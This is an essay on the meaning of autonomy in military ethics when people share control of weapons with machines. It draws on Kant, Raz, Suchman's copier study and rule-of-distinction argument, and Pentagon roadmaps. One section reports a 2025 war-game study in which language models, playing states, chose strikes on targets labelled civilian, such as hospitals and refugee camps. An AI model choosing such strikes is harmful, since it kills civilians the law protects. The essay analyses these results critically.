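# The concept of autonomy in military ethics when control is shared with machines

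## What autonomy means in liberal ethics and why military ethics relies on it

Autonomy means self-government. In moral and political philosophy, an autonomous person acts on their own reasons or principles. The ethics of war relies heavily on the assumption that soldiers and commanders are autonomous in this sense, since it holds them answerable for whom they kill. Engineers also apply the word to machines. A missile or drone has machine autonomy when it can carry out a task without further human input once someone has started it. Both senses now appear in the same arguments because armed forces divide control over weapons among commanders, operators, designers and machines. Under this arrangement, called shared control, people and machines each determine part of what a weapon or unit does. This raises the question of whether a concept developed for individuals can still be used to identify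 who is responsible.

The two senses have little to do with each other. HIIG's *The age of machine autonomy?* (2023), an essay by Thomas Christian Bächle for the Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society in Berlin, sets out the engineers' usage as a kind of ladder. An automatic device reacts when some value crosses a threshold, as a thermostat does. An automated one follows rules that people wrote out beforehand, however intricate. An autonomous one can find patterns in unfamiliar data and adapt to circumstances its programmers never spelled out. (Many writers on weapons use the word more loosely, and would count a system that runs on fixed rules so long as nobody has to intervene.)

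Autonomy in the engineer's sense is a matter of independence, not of whose reasons lie behind an action. A missile that computes its own route has some of this independence, but it has no reasons for or against hitting the target. Military ethics assumes that a private who marches, eats and fires on command, and so has almost no independence of this kind, may still be self-governing in the philosopher's sense. So when a machine gains engineering autonomy, that is no evidence that it is gaining the philosophical kind.

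### From Kant to Raz

Immanuel Kant gave the philosophical idea of autonomy its modern form in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). He argues that when a law comes from outside a person, such as from a ruler or God, the person needs some interest in obeying it, such as gaining a reward or avoiding a punishment, and the duty lasts only as long as that interest does. For example, if the only reason not to lie is to protect one's reputation, the rule has no force for a liar whom nobody will catch. Kant concludes that an unconditional duty can bind people only if they give it to themselves. He calls this autonomy, and he calls taking one's law from elsewhere heteronomy.

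Kant holds that a law we give ourselves cannot depend on anyone's particular wishes, so it must be one that every rational being could adopt. This leads him to the categorical imperative: act only on a maxim, a personal rule of conduct, that you could will as a law for everybody. He also argues that anyone who can legislate in this way has dignity and so may not be used merely as a means, as a lender is when a borrower promises repayment without intending it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003), which John Christman revised in 2025, explains that autonomy both puts a person under obligations and obliges others to respect that person. In war, the soldier who fires is bound by the moral law, and the person being aimed at has a claim to the soldier's respect because that person is bound by it too.

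Kant was writing about moral autonomy, but twentieth-century philosophers mostly wanted a broader concept, personal autonomy, which people can have or lack in any part of their lives. Harry Frankfurt's 1971 paper on freedom of the will gave them a way to analyze it. People have first-order desires, such as to smoke or to run away, and second-order desires about which of those should move them. For Frankfurt, a person has free will when the two levels match. Course notes from Pomona College summarize this as being "free to will what one wants to will". The unwilling addict craves the drug but wishes the craving did not move him to act, so he lacks the will he wants. Frankfurt's "wanton" has no second-order volitions, meaning no desires about which desire should move him, and follows whichever is strongest.

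Frankfurt did not offer this as a theory of autonomy, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* points out, but others took it up as one. Gerald Dworkin at first made autonomy depend on identifying with one's motives. But plenty of people disapprove of their own temper or vanity and remain fully responsible for what they do out of it. By 1988 Dworkin had weakened the condition, requiring only the capacity to ask whether one identifies with a desire.

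Manipulation is harder for these hierarchical accounts to handle. If someone else has shaped a person's desires, the same influence may have shaped the person's approval of them, and the problem recurs if we appeal to a still higher level of approval. Defenders respond by adding conditions on the reflection itself, for instance that it developed without distorting pressure. The problem arises in practice in armies, because basic training exists partly to change what recruits want and what they are prepared to do. A soldier who endorses his own readiness to fire may do so because of that training.

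Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), held that autonomy depends on the agent's surroundings as well as the agent's psychology. Davradou and Wood, in *The Promotion of Individual Autonomy in Environmental Ethics* (2000), list his three conditions as appropriate mental abilities, an adequate range of options, and independence, meaning freedom from coercion and manipulation. Raz illustrates the need for options with a man who has fallen into a pit. As Wall explains in *Autonomy and Options*, nobody pushed or tricked the man, and his mind may be sound, but he cannot lead his life on his own terms in the pit. Wall adds a subtler case, in which someone deliberates among what look like several options, picks one, and then learns that it was the only one open. She got what she chose, but something was missing, because autonomy also depends on what she could have done had she decided differently.

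People can be held responsible without meeting all of these conditions to a high degree. Christman distinguishes basic autonomy, the minimal status of an adult who can answer for herself, from an ideal of full authenticity that perhaps nobody reaches. He also allows autonomy to be local, so a smoker may govern her life in general but not her smoking. Military ethics needs people to have basic autonomy locally, at the moment they decide to use force.

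### The relational objection

Feminist philosophers distrusted the self-sufficient person these accounts seemed to describe. Early feminist writers suspected that the idea of autonomy promoted "masculinist" ideals of personhood, as Stoljar notes in *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* (2024). In 2000 Stoljar and Catriona Mackenzie edited *Relational Autonomy*, the collection most closely associated with the relational view of autonomy. On this view, social relations and circumstances make a person's self-government possible, or limit it.

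The standard test case is a woman who has grown up believing in the authority of husbands and, after thinking it over, endorses her subordinate position. Her desires match at both of Frankfurt's levels, but the critics still deny that she governs herself. Some would add a condition about content, for example that she recognise her own equal moral standing. Relational theorists also disagree about whether relations merely cause autonomy, as when a good upbringing helps a child learn to think for herself, or constitute it. If they constitute it, a person who stands outside the right relations is not autonomous, whatever her state of mind.

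Liberals have conceded the causal claim fairly readily, but they reply that autonomy doesn't require people to step back from every attachment at once. Will Kymlicka asks only for piecemeal reflection, in which no particular practice is beyond question. Christman asks for even less, only that people be able to change the parts of themselves from which they feel deeply alienated. Reath (1998), in *Normative dimensions of autonomy*, notes that an autonomous person may also decide on reflection to take on binding obligations, or conclude that certain ties are inescapable.

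The constitutive claim is more disputed. Christman offers as a counterexample runaway slaves, who kept seeking freedom while everyone around them denied that they could make their own decisions. Holroyd, in *Relational autonomy and paternalistic interventions*, argues that any account with a constitutive social condition fails to serve one of the main purposes of the concept of autonomy, which is to identify the people whom others may not overrule for their own good.

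Liberal and relational accounts of autonomy may be closer than their labels suggest. Raz wrote that autonomy is "in part a social ideal", since independence concerns how a person stands in relation to others. *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* (2025) argues that his account is "deeply relational", perhaps more so than earlier readers had noticed.

The causal version is easier for military ethics to accept, because a court can hold a soldier responsible while still considering how his training, unit and officers shaped him. On the constitutive version, soldiers in a brutal enough unit might not be responsible for their actions, which seems wrong. Lucy Suchman and Jutta Weber, two scholars of technology, go further than most relational theorists and place autonomy in arrangements of people and machines.

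### The soldier as a moral agent

Michael Walzer's *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), probably the most influential modern book on the ethics of war, divides responsibility between leaders and soldiers. Political leaders are responsible for starting an unjust war. Ordinary soldiers, who seldom have any say in that decision, are responsible only for how they fight. Walzer rejects the idea that discipline turns a soldier into an instrument. In his image, the trigger is part of the gun and never part of the man. He allows excuses, chiefly ignorance and duress, but being a soldier is not enough to claim them, and someone has to show that they apply to a particular soldier in a particular situation.

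International law had reached a similar position some thirty years earlier. In its 1946 judgment on the leading Nazis, the International Military Tribunal at Nuremberg wrote that "crimes against international law are committed by men, not abstract entities". The UN General Assembly affirmed the tribunal's principles that December, and in 1950 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, formulated seven of them. Under Principle IV, a person who acted on the order of a government or a superior remains responsible "provided a moral choice was in fact possible to him".

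Cassese, in *Affirmation of the Principles of International Law*, traces where the proviso came from. The tribunal's Charter had ruled out superior orders as a defence but let the judges treat them as grounds for a lighter sentence. The Commission took the idea of moral choice from the judgment and dropped the Charter's line about sentencing, which it thought was a matter for the courts.

Members of the International Law Commission disagreed about whether superior orders could excuse a crime. According to the minutes for 15 June 1950, in the Commission's *Formulation of the Nürnberg Principles* (1950), James Brierly maintained that no country's law recognised superior orders as a defence once someone had committed a crime. Faris el-Khoury explained that in his country's law, which drew on Islamic law, an order did not in itself excuse anyone, but an order from a chief with the power to enforce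 it might. El-Khoury's reservation is about coercion, and in that light the Commission's "moral choice" comes close to a lawyer's shorthand for what Raz would later call options and independence.

The General Assembly never formally adopted the Commission's text. Cassese thinks it debatable whether the principles were already customary law in 1950, though lawyers now widely treat them as such. The Rome Statute, which established the International Criminal Court, has a differently worded rule on orders. Under its article 33, orders never excuse genocide or crimes against humanity. They can excuse a war crime only if the soldier was legally obliged to obey and did not know the order was unlawful, and the order was not manifestly unlawful. In practice, this means soldiers must refuse a plainly unlawful order, a duty that armies teach their recruits.

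Principle IV makes a soldier's responsibility depend on whether he could choose, and article 33 on what he knew and how obvious the wrong was. An order to shoot prisoners is an easy case under either. An order to shell a set of coordinates is much harder, because the gunner may have no way to find out that the building there is a clinic. Nobody is forcing him to fire, so in one sense he could refuse, but he has nothing to base a refusal on. This problem can arise without a computer, since any gunner who fires at a target someone else has chosen is in much the same position.

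### Obedience and self-government

An older difficulty is that soldiers are expected to obey. Armies train soldiers in obedience, punish disobedience, and could hardly function if every private reconsidered every decision. The American philosopher Robert Paul Wolff states the conflict between authority and autonomy sharply in *In Defense of Anarchism* (1970). He argues that the mark of the state is authority, the right to rule, while a person's primary obligation is autonomy, "the refusal to be ruled". On his account, an autonomous person may still do what the law requires for his own reasons, but he will deny any duty to obey the laws simply because they are the laws. Wolff was writing about the state, but his description fits military commands better than most statutes, since a soldier is supposed to act because the officer said so.

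The fact that many soldiers volunteer does little to answer Wolff. In the reconstruction that *A Critique of Pure Anarchism* (2020) gives before attacking his argument, Wolff also believes that people are normally obliged to remain autonomous, so they cannot simply sign their autonomy away. Wall draws a related distinction between living autonomously and autonomously choosing a life that is not autonomous. His example comes from John Stuart Mill, who thought that Mormon women entered polygamous marriages freely and that the marriages enslaved them. A volunteer under orders could be in a comparable position. If so, the volunteer's free choice was to enlist, but a tribunal will examine a choice made years later while serving.

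Raz holds that people can obey an authority and still act on their own reasons. In *The Problem of Authority*, he asks what could justify subjecting one's will to another's, and defends what he calls the service conception. On this view, an authority is legitimate if people conform better to the reasons that already apply to them by following its directives than by relying on their own judgement, and if getting the matter right is more important than deciding it for oneself.

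A rifleman, for example, has reasons of his own to protect his comrades and spare bystanders. His company commander has the radio reports and can see the whole street. If he hits the right people more often by following her orders than by trusting his own guesses, obeying her is a way of acting on his reasons. An order to shoot prisoners fails this test because obeying it would serve no reason of that kind, so Raz's theory agrees here with the rule on manifestly unlawful orders.

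It is still an open question whether this removes Wolff's conflict or only makes it manageable, and *The Razian Response to Philosophical Anarchism* (Gur, 2024) contrasts the two positions again. One weak point, at least in the military case, is that a soldier needs to be able to tell whether the commander is reliable, and armies give privates little opportunity to check. A soldier might satisfy Raz's conditions by luck under a good officer and fail them under a bad one, without being able to tell the difference.

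Even a soldier who obeys almost completely retains some autonomy, however. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* presents an argument that only the agent has the power to initiate her action. An order is therefore carried out only when the soldier acts on it. This is a thin sort of autonomy, since it establishes that the soldier acted but not how much he understood. It still gives military ethics its starting point, and it presupposes that a soldier performs the action.

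### Weapons, loops and four questions

Some weapons remove that soldier from the final step. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. A decision-support system is software that analyses data and recommends targets or actions to a person who formally decides. Whichever they use, armed forces must follow the rule of distinction in the law of war, which allows them to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. The rule can be very hard to apply when, for example, a man carrying a rifle across a field may be a fighter or a farmer.

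Writers often classify systems by the human's role. With a human in the loop, a person directly initiates each attack. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself and a person can prevent or abort its actions. A system with the human out of the loop no longer requires human control, although, as HIIG notes, people usually go on monitoring it. Bächle thinks this scheme describes a relation between people and machines more than a property of the machine. It also leaves out how well the person can judge. Someone in the loop might have an hour to study a target or ten seconds, and Bächle asks how a decision can express a person's intentions when a system has preselected the options. That is close to Wall's case of the chooser who had only one option all along.

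Raz's defence of obedience concerns authorities who issue directives, so it does not clearly extend to software that makes recommendations. An officer who identifies combatants more accurately by following a program's recommendations than by using her own judgement appears to have the same reason to defer as the rifleman. But the program's good average record is a poor guide to a particular recommendation if she cannot tell when it is likely to be wrong.

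In the simplest liberal account of a killing, one person decides on the purpose, sees what is there, could hold back, and answers for the result. When people share control with machines, these roles can be split up, and four questions help to identify which person or machine, if any, has each one.

1. Who set the goal? For Kant, self-government begins with giving oneself the law. In an army the purpose usually comes from above, and a machine's objective comes from whoever specified it, so the question is whose purpose the weapon served and who else took it on as their own.

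2. Who interpreted the situation? Somebody, or some piece of software, had to classify this shape as a tank and this man as a combatant. The rule of distinction depends on that step, and so does a soldier's chance of recognising that an order is unlawful.

3. Who could refuse or stop? This is the "moral choice" of Principle IV. A button that halts an attack is only part of it, because the person at the button also needs time, information and enough freedom from pressure to use it.

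4. Who answered afterwards? Philosophers speak of a responsibility gap when a machine causes harm and nobody can fairly hold any person responsible for it. Whether anyone did in fact answer, before a court, an inquiry or a superior, is a separate matter. The absence of a culprit is weak evidence of a gap, since armed forces have other reasons for not finding one.

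## The photocopier study and the judgement that rules require

Lucy Suchman's argument about autonomy in war goes back to a study of people struggling with a photocopier. Suchman, an anthropologist, spent twenty years at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC), where some of her colleagues were trying to build machines that could hold a conversation. *Plans and Situated Actions* (Suchman, 1985) described what happened when beginners used one such machine, and Cambridge University Press published it as a book in 1987. Her conclusion covers plans and instructions in general, and in 2016 she applied it to the rules on whom soldiers may attack.

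### The copier and its expert help system

Users had complained that a large Xerox copier was too complicated. Suchman spent about twenty hours watching newcomers use it in offices, and found she was as confused as they were. PARC's researchers then built a computer system to guide people through each job. *The Bluebonnet Expert Help System* (Fikes, 1983), a set of slides by one of those researchers, outlined what the system had to do: get a description of the task from the user, decide how to do it, and direct the work. This was in keeping with the artificial intelligence of the day. *On rereading* (Duguid, 2013) explains that its practitioners thought they could reduce a human problem to a goal, for which a machine would then develop and carry out a plan.

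The user first answered on-screen questions about her originals and the copies she wanted. The program matched her answers to a stored procedure and showed her the steps one display at a time. Each display ended with an action that the copier's sensors could detect, such as closing a cover, which brought up the next display. To choose a display, the program started from the last step of the job and worked back until it found what still needed doing. When one pair repeated a job with their document still on the glass and the cover closed, the program skipped the loading instructions and went straight to the Start button, although it kept no record of what they had done before.

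Suchman picked tasks that had given newcomers trouble, left first-time users alone with the machine, and filmed them. She encouraged them to work in pairs because two people sharing a simple task have to tell each other what they think is going on, so the camera would record their reasoning. She set out the transcripts in four columns, from left to right: what the users said and did that the machine could not detect, the few actions it could detect, what the machine showed the users, and the designer's reason for that response. Reading across, she could find where the users' understanding diverged from the designer's assumptions.

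### Four copies of page one

One pair of users wanted four copies of a document with three loose pages. A display told them to place all of their originals in the document handler, the tray that feeds pages into the copier. They loaded only the first page, as older copiers required, and seem not to have consulted the instruction.

| What the users did | What they took it to mean | What the program had to go on |
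|---|---|---|
| Put one page in the tray | Page one is ready to copy | There is a document in the tray, so loading is complete |
| Selected Start | Make four copies of page one | Make four copies of the document |
| Asked "So it made four of the first?" and looked at the display | The display agrees | Nothing |
| Took out page one | This makes room for page two | The original is out, so the copies come out next |
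| Put in page two | Page two is ready to copy | There is an original in the tray, and it has to come out |

The display now showed an instruction to remove the original. One user read it aloud and replied that she had moved the original and put in the second. She thought the job could go on, but the program required the tray to be empty at that stage, and there was a sheet in it. The users waited for the machine, which would do nothing until they acted.

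Anyone who knew the copier would have caught the mistake when the user asked whether it had made four copies of the first page. But the program had no access to speech and could detect only a sheet in the tray, which was consistent with a one-page document. Suchman concedes that a designer could have added a check for more than one sheet. That would have helped this pair but obstructed the next person who had only one page.

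The users treated each new display as confirmation of what they had just done, as they would have treated a human instructor's response. Suchman also recounts an experiment by the sociologist Harold Garfinkel, in which students asked a supposed counsellor yes-or-no questions about their personal problems and received random answers. The students found advice in the answers, and when two answers conflicted, they thought of a reason why. Officers who approve a program's recommendations could likewise think up the program's reasons themselves.

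Even in this case, the four questions about shared control have untidy answers. The users set the goal, though they could state it only in terms the designer had provided. The users and the program interpreted the situation differently. The users could have stopped at any time, but every display gave them a reason to carry on. Nobody had to answer for the wasted paper. If anyone took the blame, it was probably the users, since Suchman notes that people who regard instructions as authoritative tend to look for the fault in how they carried them out.

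### Why a plan cannot settle everything in advance

The instruction about the originals was not badly written. It has to serve every customer, so the word "all" cannot give a number of pages, and each customer has to connect "all" to the document in her hand. A longer instruction would not remove this dependence, because it would contain more words that the reader has to connect to the things in front of her, and explaining those words would add still more.

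Garfinkel once asked his students to write down a short conversation on the left of a page and, on the right, what the speakers had understood each other to be talking about. The task grew as he demanded more precision, and when he told them that he would read only what they had literally written, they gave up. Suchman thinks they were right to give up, because each clarification added to what they had to clarify. At some point instructions have to rely on a reader who can see what they apply to.

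Suchman compares a plan to a map. A mapmaker can leave most things out because the traveller also has the terrain, and plans made beforehand are vague for the same reason. Nobody can learn from the map alone how it corresponds to the ground. Accounts given afterwards also leave out most of what people did to make the plan work. Suchman calls what happens in between situated action, which people work out in particular circumstances and which a plan or rule can guide but never fully specify. Plans are therefore resources for action that people draw up, consult and cite later to explain themselves.

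Suchman's claim covers the cases where everything goes to plan, because somebody still had to fit the plan to the occasion. Readers often take it to mean that people improvise when plans fail, but Suchman (2021), in *Talk with Machines, Redux*, calls that a mistranslation.

The videotapes alone could not establish anything so general, because they show beginners using one program with very few sensors, on tasks that Suchman chose because people found them hard. The general claim depends mainly on the argument that explanations need further explanation, which would hold even if every user had got perfect copies. A well-known precursor is Ludwig Wittgenstein's argument in the *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) that a rule can be interpreted so that any course of action accords with it.

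### Vera and Simon's objection

The best-known attack on the situated-action school came from Alonso Vera and Herbert Simon, two cognitive scientists at Carnegie Mellon University. Simon had helped to found artificial intelligence in the 1950s, and the approach that the school criticised was largely his. It explained thinking as the manipulation of symbols, which are stored descriptions of the world that a program operates on by rules. In *Situated Action* (1993), Vera and Simon read the school as claiming that such models could not explain how people deal with a changing environment, and that planning and representation were irrelevant in everyday life. They rejected both claims, arguing that symbolic programs already coped with fast tasks in complicated surroundings and that the systems their opponents admired were symbolic too.

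The objection, applied to the copier, is that its help system was merely a poor example of what a program can do. A program can take in new information, update its description of the scene and choose again, rather than follow a fixed procedure from start to finish. One with better sensors and a more detailed description would have detected pages two and three.

Suchman replied in the same issue of the journal with *Response to Vera and Simon's situated action* (1993). The charge about planning misdescribes her view, since she never called plans irrelevant and spent much of her study on how people use them. In her 2021 afterword, she still holds that every plan presupposes abilities that nobody can fully specify. In *Situated action*, another response to Vera and Simon, Clancey (1993) objected that the descriptions in a program are the work of a human interpreter and shouldn't be confused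 with whatever represents the world in a brain. According to *Situated cognition*, a later philosophical paper, Vera and Simon rebutted many of the school's claims but overlooked an important reading of its arguments.

The two sides were partly arguing about different things. Vera and Simon defended the view that a program can behave sensibly in a changing world, and the argument about plans is compatible with that view. It implies only that the program would have to do some interpreting, and that its designers could not do all of it beforehand. Whether any machine could interpret well enough was an open engineering question in 1993.

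### The briefing to the UN weapons talks

In April 2016 Suchman took her argument to Geneva, where governments were discussing autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. Her briefing paper, *Situational awareness and adherence to the principle of distinction* (2016), starts from military discipline, which she describes as action according to rule. Nobody can know the exact conditions of combat beforehand, so a rule leaves soldiers to judge whether it covers the situation they face. Suchman regards the rule's vagueness as useful because it lets the same rule apply in unforeseen circumstances. But soldiers can apply such a rule only if they have what armed forces call situational awareness, an understanding of what is going on around them.

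The rule of distinction depends heavily on that understanding. Protocol I of 1977, an addition to the Geneva Conventions, defines a civilian as essentially anyone who is not a combatant, and it lists no features by which to recognise one. A programmer might try to recognise combatants instead and treat everybody else as a civilian. This could work tolerably well against an army in uniform, but Suchman observes that combatants in contemporary wars mostly don't wear uniforms. The 1949 Convention is even less help to a programmer because it appeals to common sense.

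She argues that machines need exactly what the law leaves out, because designers must specify unambiguously the conditions under which a machine is to act. She concludes that nobody can do this for distinction, that lethal autonomous weapons therefore violate the law of war, and that states should prohibit them. Her argument concerns only human targets, and she sets aside defensive systems that respond to an unambiguous signal from an incoming uncrewed device. She also remarks that autonomy is best understood as something that particular configurations of people and technologies make possible.

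Under a hypothetical rule of engagement, soldiers guarding a supply road may fire on anyone who is planting a bomb beside it. At dusk a sentry sees a man kneel beside the road, dig a hole and lay wire in it. The wire could lead to an explosive, or the man could be a farmer burying the cable of an irrigation pump. The two cases look alike through a thermal camera, but the rule permits the sentry to fire only in the first.

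A good sentry will look for other things. Perhaps it is planting season, a pump stands forty metres away, and children are playing near the hole. A designer could add an exception to the rule so that the system holds fire near irrigation equipment. But a bomber can also dig beside a pump, and will prefer to once he learns of the exception. Suchman herself notes that opponents work hard to defeat any assumption about how they will behave. The designer then has to add a condition about children, specifying how near they must be and what counts as playing. However long the rule gets, somebody or something still has to judge whether it applies to this scene.

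Sentries get this wrong too. Suchman accepts that the judgement has become harder for people because fighters mix with civilians, networks carry more noise along with the information, and automation leaves less time to decide. She argues that the rule cannot work without judgement, which is true even if a frightened soldier judges badly.

Testing has the same problem. Suchman draws on David Parnas, a computer scientist who in 1985 criticised the software planned for the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American project to shoot down nuclear missiles. A program is correct if it does what its specification requires, and reliable if it also works in the conditions it meets in use, including those the specification doesn't fit. Engineers can check correctness in a simulation, but to check reliability they need repeated trials under realistic conditions or experience of the system in service.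 Suchman thinks neither is possible for complex weapons that kill. A roadside system specified to fire on every man who dug a hole and laid wire in it would be correct even when it killed the farmer for doing so.

"Neither is possible" may be too strong, because an army at war does gain experience with its weapons. But early errors kill people while it learns, and the enemy changes his habits in the meantime.

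### Language models and the rule of distinction

Suchman's case for a ban combines the conceptual claim that no rule determines how it should be applied with the empirical claim that machines cannot interpret situations well enough to apply the rule of distinction. She infers the second from the first by assuming that a machine can act only on conditions its designers specified in advance.

That was plainly true of the copier, and in 2016 it was still a fair assumption about most weapons. Suchman argued in a footnote that machine-learning algorithms still depend on data in specified formats, whereas people deal with open-ended input. She wrote that there was no evidence of progress in giving machines the situational awareness that distinction requires. In *Lucy Suchman in Conversation with Ana Gross* (2021), she said that she watched artificial intelligence for anything that would radically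 change her argument, "but so far nothing has". In her view, each new round of the technology works by restricting the machine's environment to what its makers prepared it for.

Language models have since undercut the assumption. Their designers fix the format of the input, such as text or images, but not its subject, and nobody supplies a list of conditions. A model of 2025 or 2026 can discuss how a rule written in ordinary language applies to a case that nobody foresaw. Given written descriptions of the two roadside scenes, it can pick out the pump and the children and explain why they matter. It would also have solved the copier problem easily, because it could have understood the user's question about the four copies.

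So the claim that there has been no progress is out of date. It is harder to tell how much of that progress would carry over to a battlefield. Whoever wrote the description of the roadside had already done much of the work by noticing the pump in the dusk and deciding it was worth mentioning. A weapon would have to do that from its own sensors, against people trying to mislead it.

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) examined how language models choose targets in a simulated crisis. Each simulation had six fictional states, all run by the same model, and lasted 14 turns. On every turn, each state chose up to three actions from a fixed menu of 30, which ranged from diplomatic messages to air strikes. The strikes included five on military targets, five on civilian targets such as a hospital or a refugee camp, and five on dual-use targets such as a bridge or a power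 station. Dual-use targets serve both civilians and armed forces, and an attacker may sometimes lawfully hit them. Another prompt summarised the results and started the next turn. Drinkall ran 30 simulations with each of three models, with ten set in the South China Sea, ten in Eastern Europe and ten in the Middle East.

| Model | Civilian strikes per simulation (95% interval) | Simulations with any civilian strike | Dual-use strikes per simulation |
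|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 (Meta) | 3.47 (2.03–4.91) | about 67% | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 1.50 (0.41–2.59) | about 33% | 16.83 |
| Gemini-2.5 (Google) | 0.90 (0.11–1.69) | about 17% | 14.77 |

The intervals are wide. Only the difference between LLaMA-3.1 and Gemini-2.5 in the number of civilian strikes is statistically secure, and the region had no detectable effect on that number. If every state used all its actions, a simulation contained 252 choices, so even LLaMA-3.1 picked a civilian target in only about 1.4 per cent of them, but any one of those targets may be a hospital.

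Drinkall also gave each civilian and dual-use target an expected number of civilian deaths, averaged from three historical attacks. A bridge scored 5 and a hospital 210. Across all models, the average score of the strikes they chose rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. The scores are rough, as Drinkall says, and are mainly useful for comparing models and turns. But the rise suggests that a model that behaves acceptably at the start of a crisis may not continue to.

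None of this directly tests whether a machine can tell a civilian from a combatant. The menu labelled the refugee camp as such, so the models did not have to recognise it. They struck targets already identified to them as civilian, which is a failure of restraint. A gunner who shells a building he knows is a hospital fails in the same way. Suchman's briefing is about the soldier who cannot tell what the building is. A machine would need both to recognise civilian targets and to refrain from striking them, and evidence of one ability is not evidence of the other.

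The results are also limited in scope. GPT-4o and LLaMA-3.1 both came out in 2024 and are well behind the models of late 2026. The two tested models played governments in a war game, and no people played the same game, so their rates can't be compared with a human rate. Drinkall presents the work as a method for testing models before armed forces use them, not as a forecast of how specially adapted military systems would behave.

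If the empirical claim keeps weakening, and a later model interprets a roadside scene as well as a good sentry does, the conceptual claim would still hold and would apply to the model as it does to the sentry. A commander who gave the model the rule about bombs would not have decided whether the farmer dies, because that would depend on how the model applied the rule. An inquiry could not find out who was at fault by reading the rule alone. Parnas's distinction would also matter more, because without a written specification of a civilian, engineers cannot check whether the model is correct and can only find out how it performs in use.

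But the conceptual claim alone does not justify a ban, because it is true of every interpreter, human or machine. Without the empirical claim, Suchman would need another reason why the interpreter should be a person. The law may provide one. Drinkall quotes the lawyer Marco Sassòli's reminder that "only human beings are addressees of International Humanitarian Law". A court can question and punish a sentry who misreads the scene, but if a model misreads it, the court has to look for somebody else, such as the officer who chose to rely on the model, and ask what grounds the officer had for trusting it.

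## The Pentagon's roadmaps and the self-directed machine

If rules need an interpreter, an army that buys machines to act on its rules has to decide what kind of interpreter it wants. The US Department of Defense tried to describe one in its Unmanned Systems Integrated Roadmaps. These planning documents, revised every few years, set out what the department hopes to develop in drones, ground robots and uncrewed boats. Suchman quoted the 2011 edition, which covers fiscal years 2011 to 2036, in her Geneva briefing. That same year, she and Jutta Weber published a chapter with a close reading of the 2013 edition, which covers fiscal years 2013 to 2038. In it, they argue at length that autonomy belongs to arrangements of people and machines.

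### The 2011 and 2013 editions

In a passage Suchman quotes, the 2011 edition contrasts automatic systems with autonomous ones. An automatic system is "fully preprogrammed". It can hold a course, as an autopilot does in a crosswind, but it cannot work out a path to "some given goal" or choose the goal. Autonomous systems are "self-directed toward a goal" and "governed by laws and strategies that direct their behavior", and they can pursue the goal in unpredictable situations.

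"Self-directed" could mean that a machine chooses only how to reach a goal it has been given, or that it chooses the goal too. The Pentagon meant the first, though a reader could easily assume that autonomous systems do both, since automatic systems can do neither. The same passage calls the goal human-directed. The edition also ranks systems on four levels, from human operated to fully autonomous, and people supply the goals even at the top level. Kant would have called such a machine heteronomous, because other people wrote its laws.

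The 2013 edition places more emphasis on operating without people. An article from AFCEA, an association for military communications, quotes its description of automation as technology used "to decrease or eliminate specific human activities". Air & Space Forces Magazine quotes its prediction that autonomy "will be critical to future conflicts". The chapter *Human–machine autonomies* (Weber and Suchman, 2016) opens with another sentence from the edition, in which the Pentagon wrote that research is advancing from automatic systems that require human control toward autonomous ones "able to make decisions and react without human interaction". The department added that it would continue to consider the implications carefully.

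That sentence describes research as advancing by itself while the department looks on and considers, yet the department pays for much of the research. Weber and Suchman object to portraying automation as an inevitable advance and the rest of us as its "interested observers". They want readers to see automation as the result of practices that people can still change.

### How the individual got into the machine

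Weber and Suchman's chapter starts from the rule of distinction. Opponents of autonomous weapons usually argue that people can apply this rule and machines cannot. Weber and Suchman also oppose these weapons, but they think the debate needs a larger unit of analysis than the single human or the single machine. They trace this focus to the Enlightenment idea of the individual as a separate person who perceives the world, reasons about it and then acts. Two schools of engineering challenged that idea, but they argue that each also rebuilt it inside the machine.

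Cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, came first. During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow worked on a device to help anti-aircraft guns hit swerving planes. They treated pilot, gunner and gun as parts of one loop of errors and corrections. In 1943, they and the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth applied the same idea to purpose in general. On their account, a torpedo that homes in on the noise of a ship has a purpose, even without a reasoning mind, because it steers by the gap between its course and its target.

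This seems to do away with the individual, but if purpose is self-correction, the torpedo has a kind of self, and an engineer can build a small self-governing agent out of a microphone and a rudder. The literary scholar Katherine Hayles, in a chapter that Schultz (1999) apparently reposted to a mailing list, finds a similar tension in Wiener. She writes that the values of liberal humanism "deeply inform Wiener's thinking", including the idea of a coherent, rational self with a right to autonomy. Wiener had used cybernetics to make weapons more effective, but he gave up military research after the war and opposed lobotomy when others were endorsing it.

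The Australian roboticist Rodney Brooks challenged a different part of the Enlightenment picture in *Intelligence without Representation* (1991), which argued for behaviour-based robotics. Earlier robots built an internal model of a room, made a plan and then moved. Brooks dropped the central model and layered simple behaviours, such as avoiding obstacles and wandering, each of which connected sensors fairly directly to wheels. The robot's performance depended on how these behaviours worked in the actual room. This is quite close to Suchman's idea of situated action. But Brooks called his robots "Creatures" and wanted them to cope with the world unaided. That name leaves out the person who still had to charge the batteries and decide that wandering was worth doing.

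Weber and Suchman cite the 2013 roadmap as an example of the same pattern. The roadmap describes an autonomous system that decides and reacts by itself, so abilities that depend on many people appear to belong to one device.

The historical argument is suggestive but not conclusive. Pentagon planners could share a vocabulary with Wiener or Brooks without having taken their idea from them, and an engineer could fairly reply that "self-directed" only means that nobody is operating the machine by hand. The argument is stronger as a criticism of what the roadmaps leave out. Planning documents influence spending, and a department that thinks it is buying machines that don't depend on people may spend too little on the crews, training and maintenance they will need.

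### Barad and the idea of a configuration

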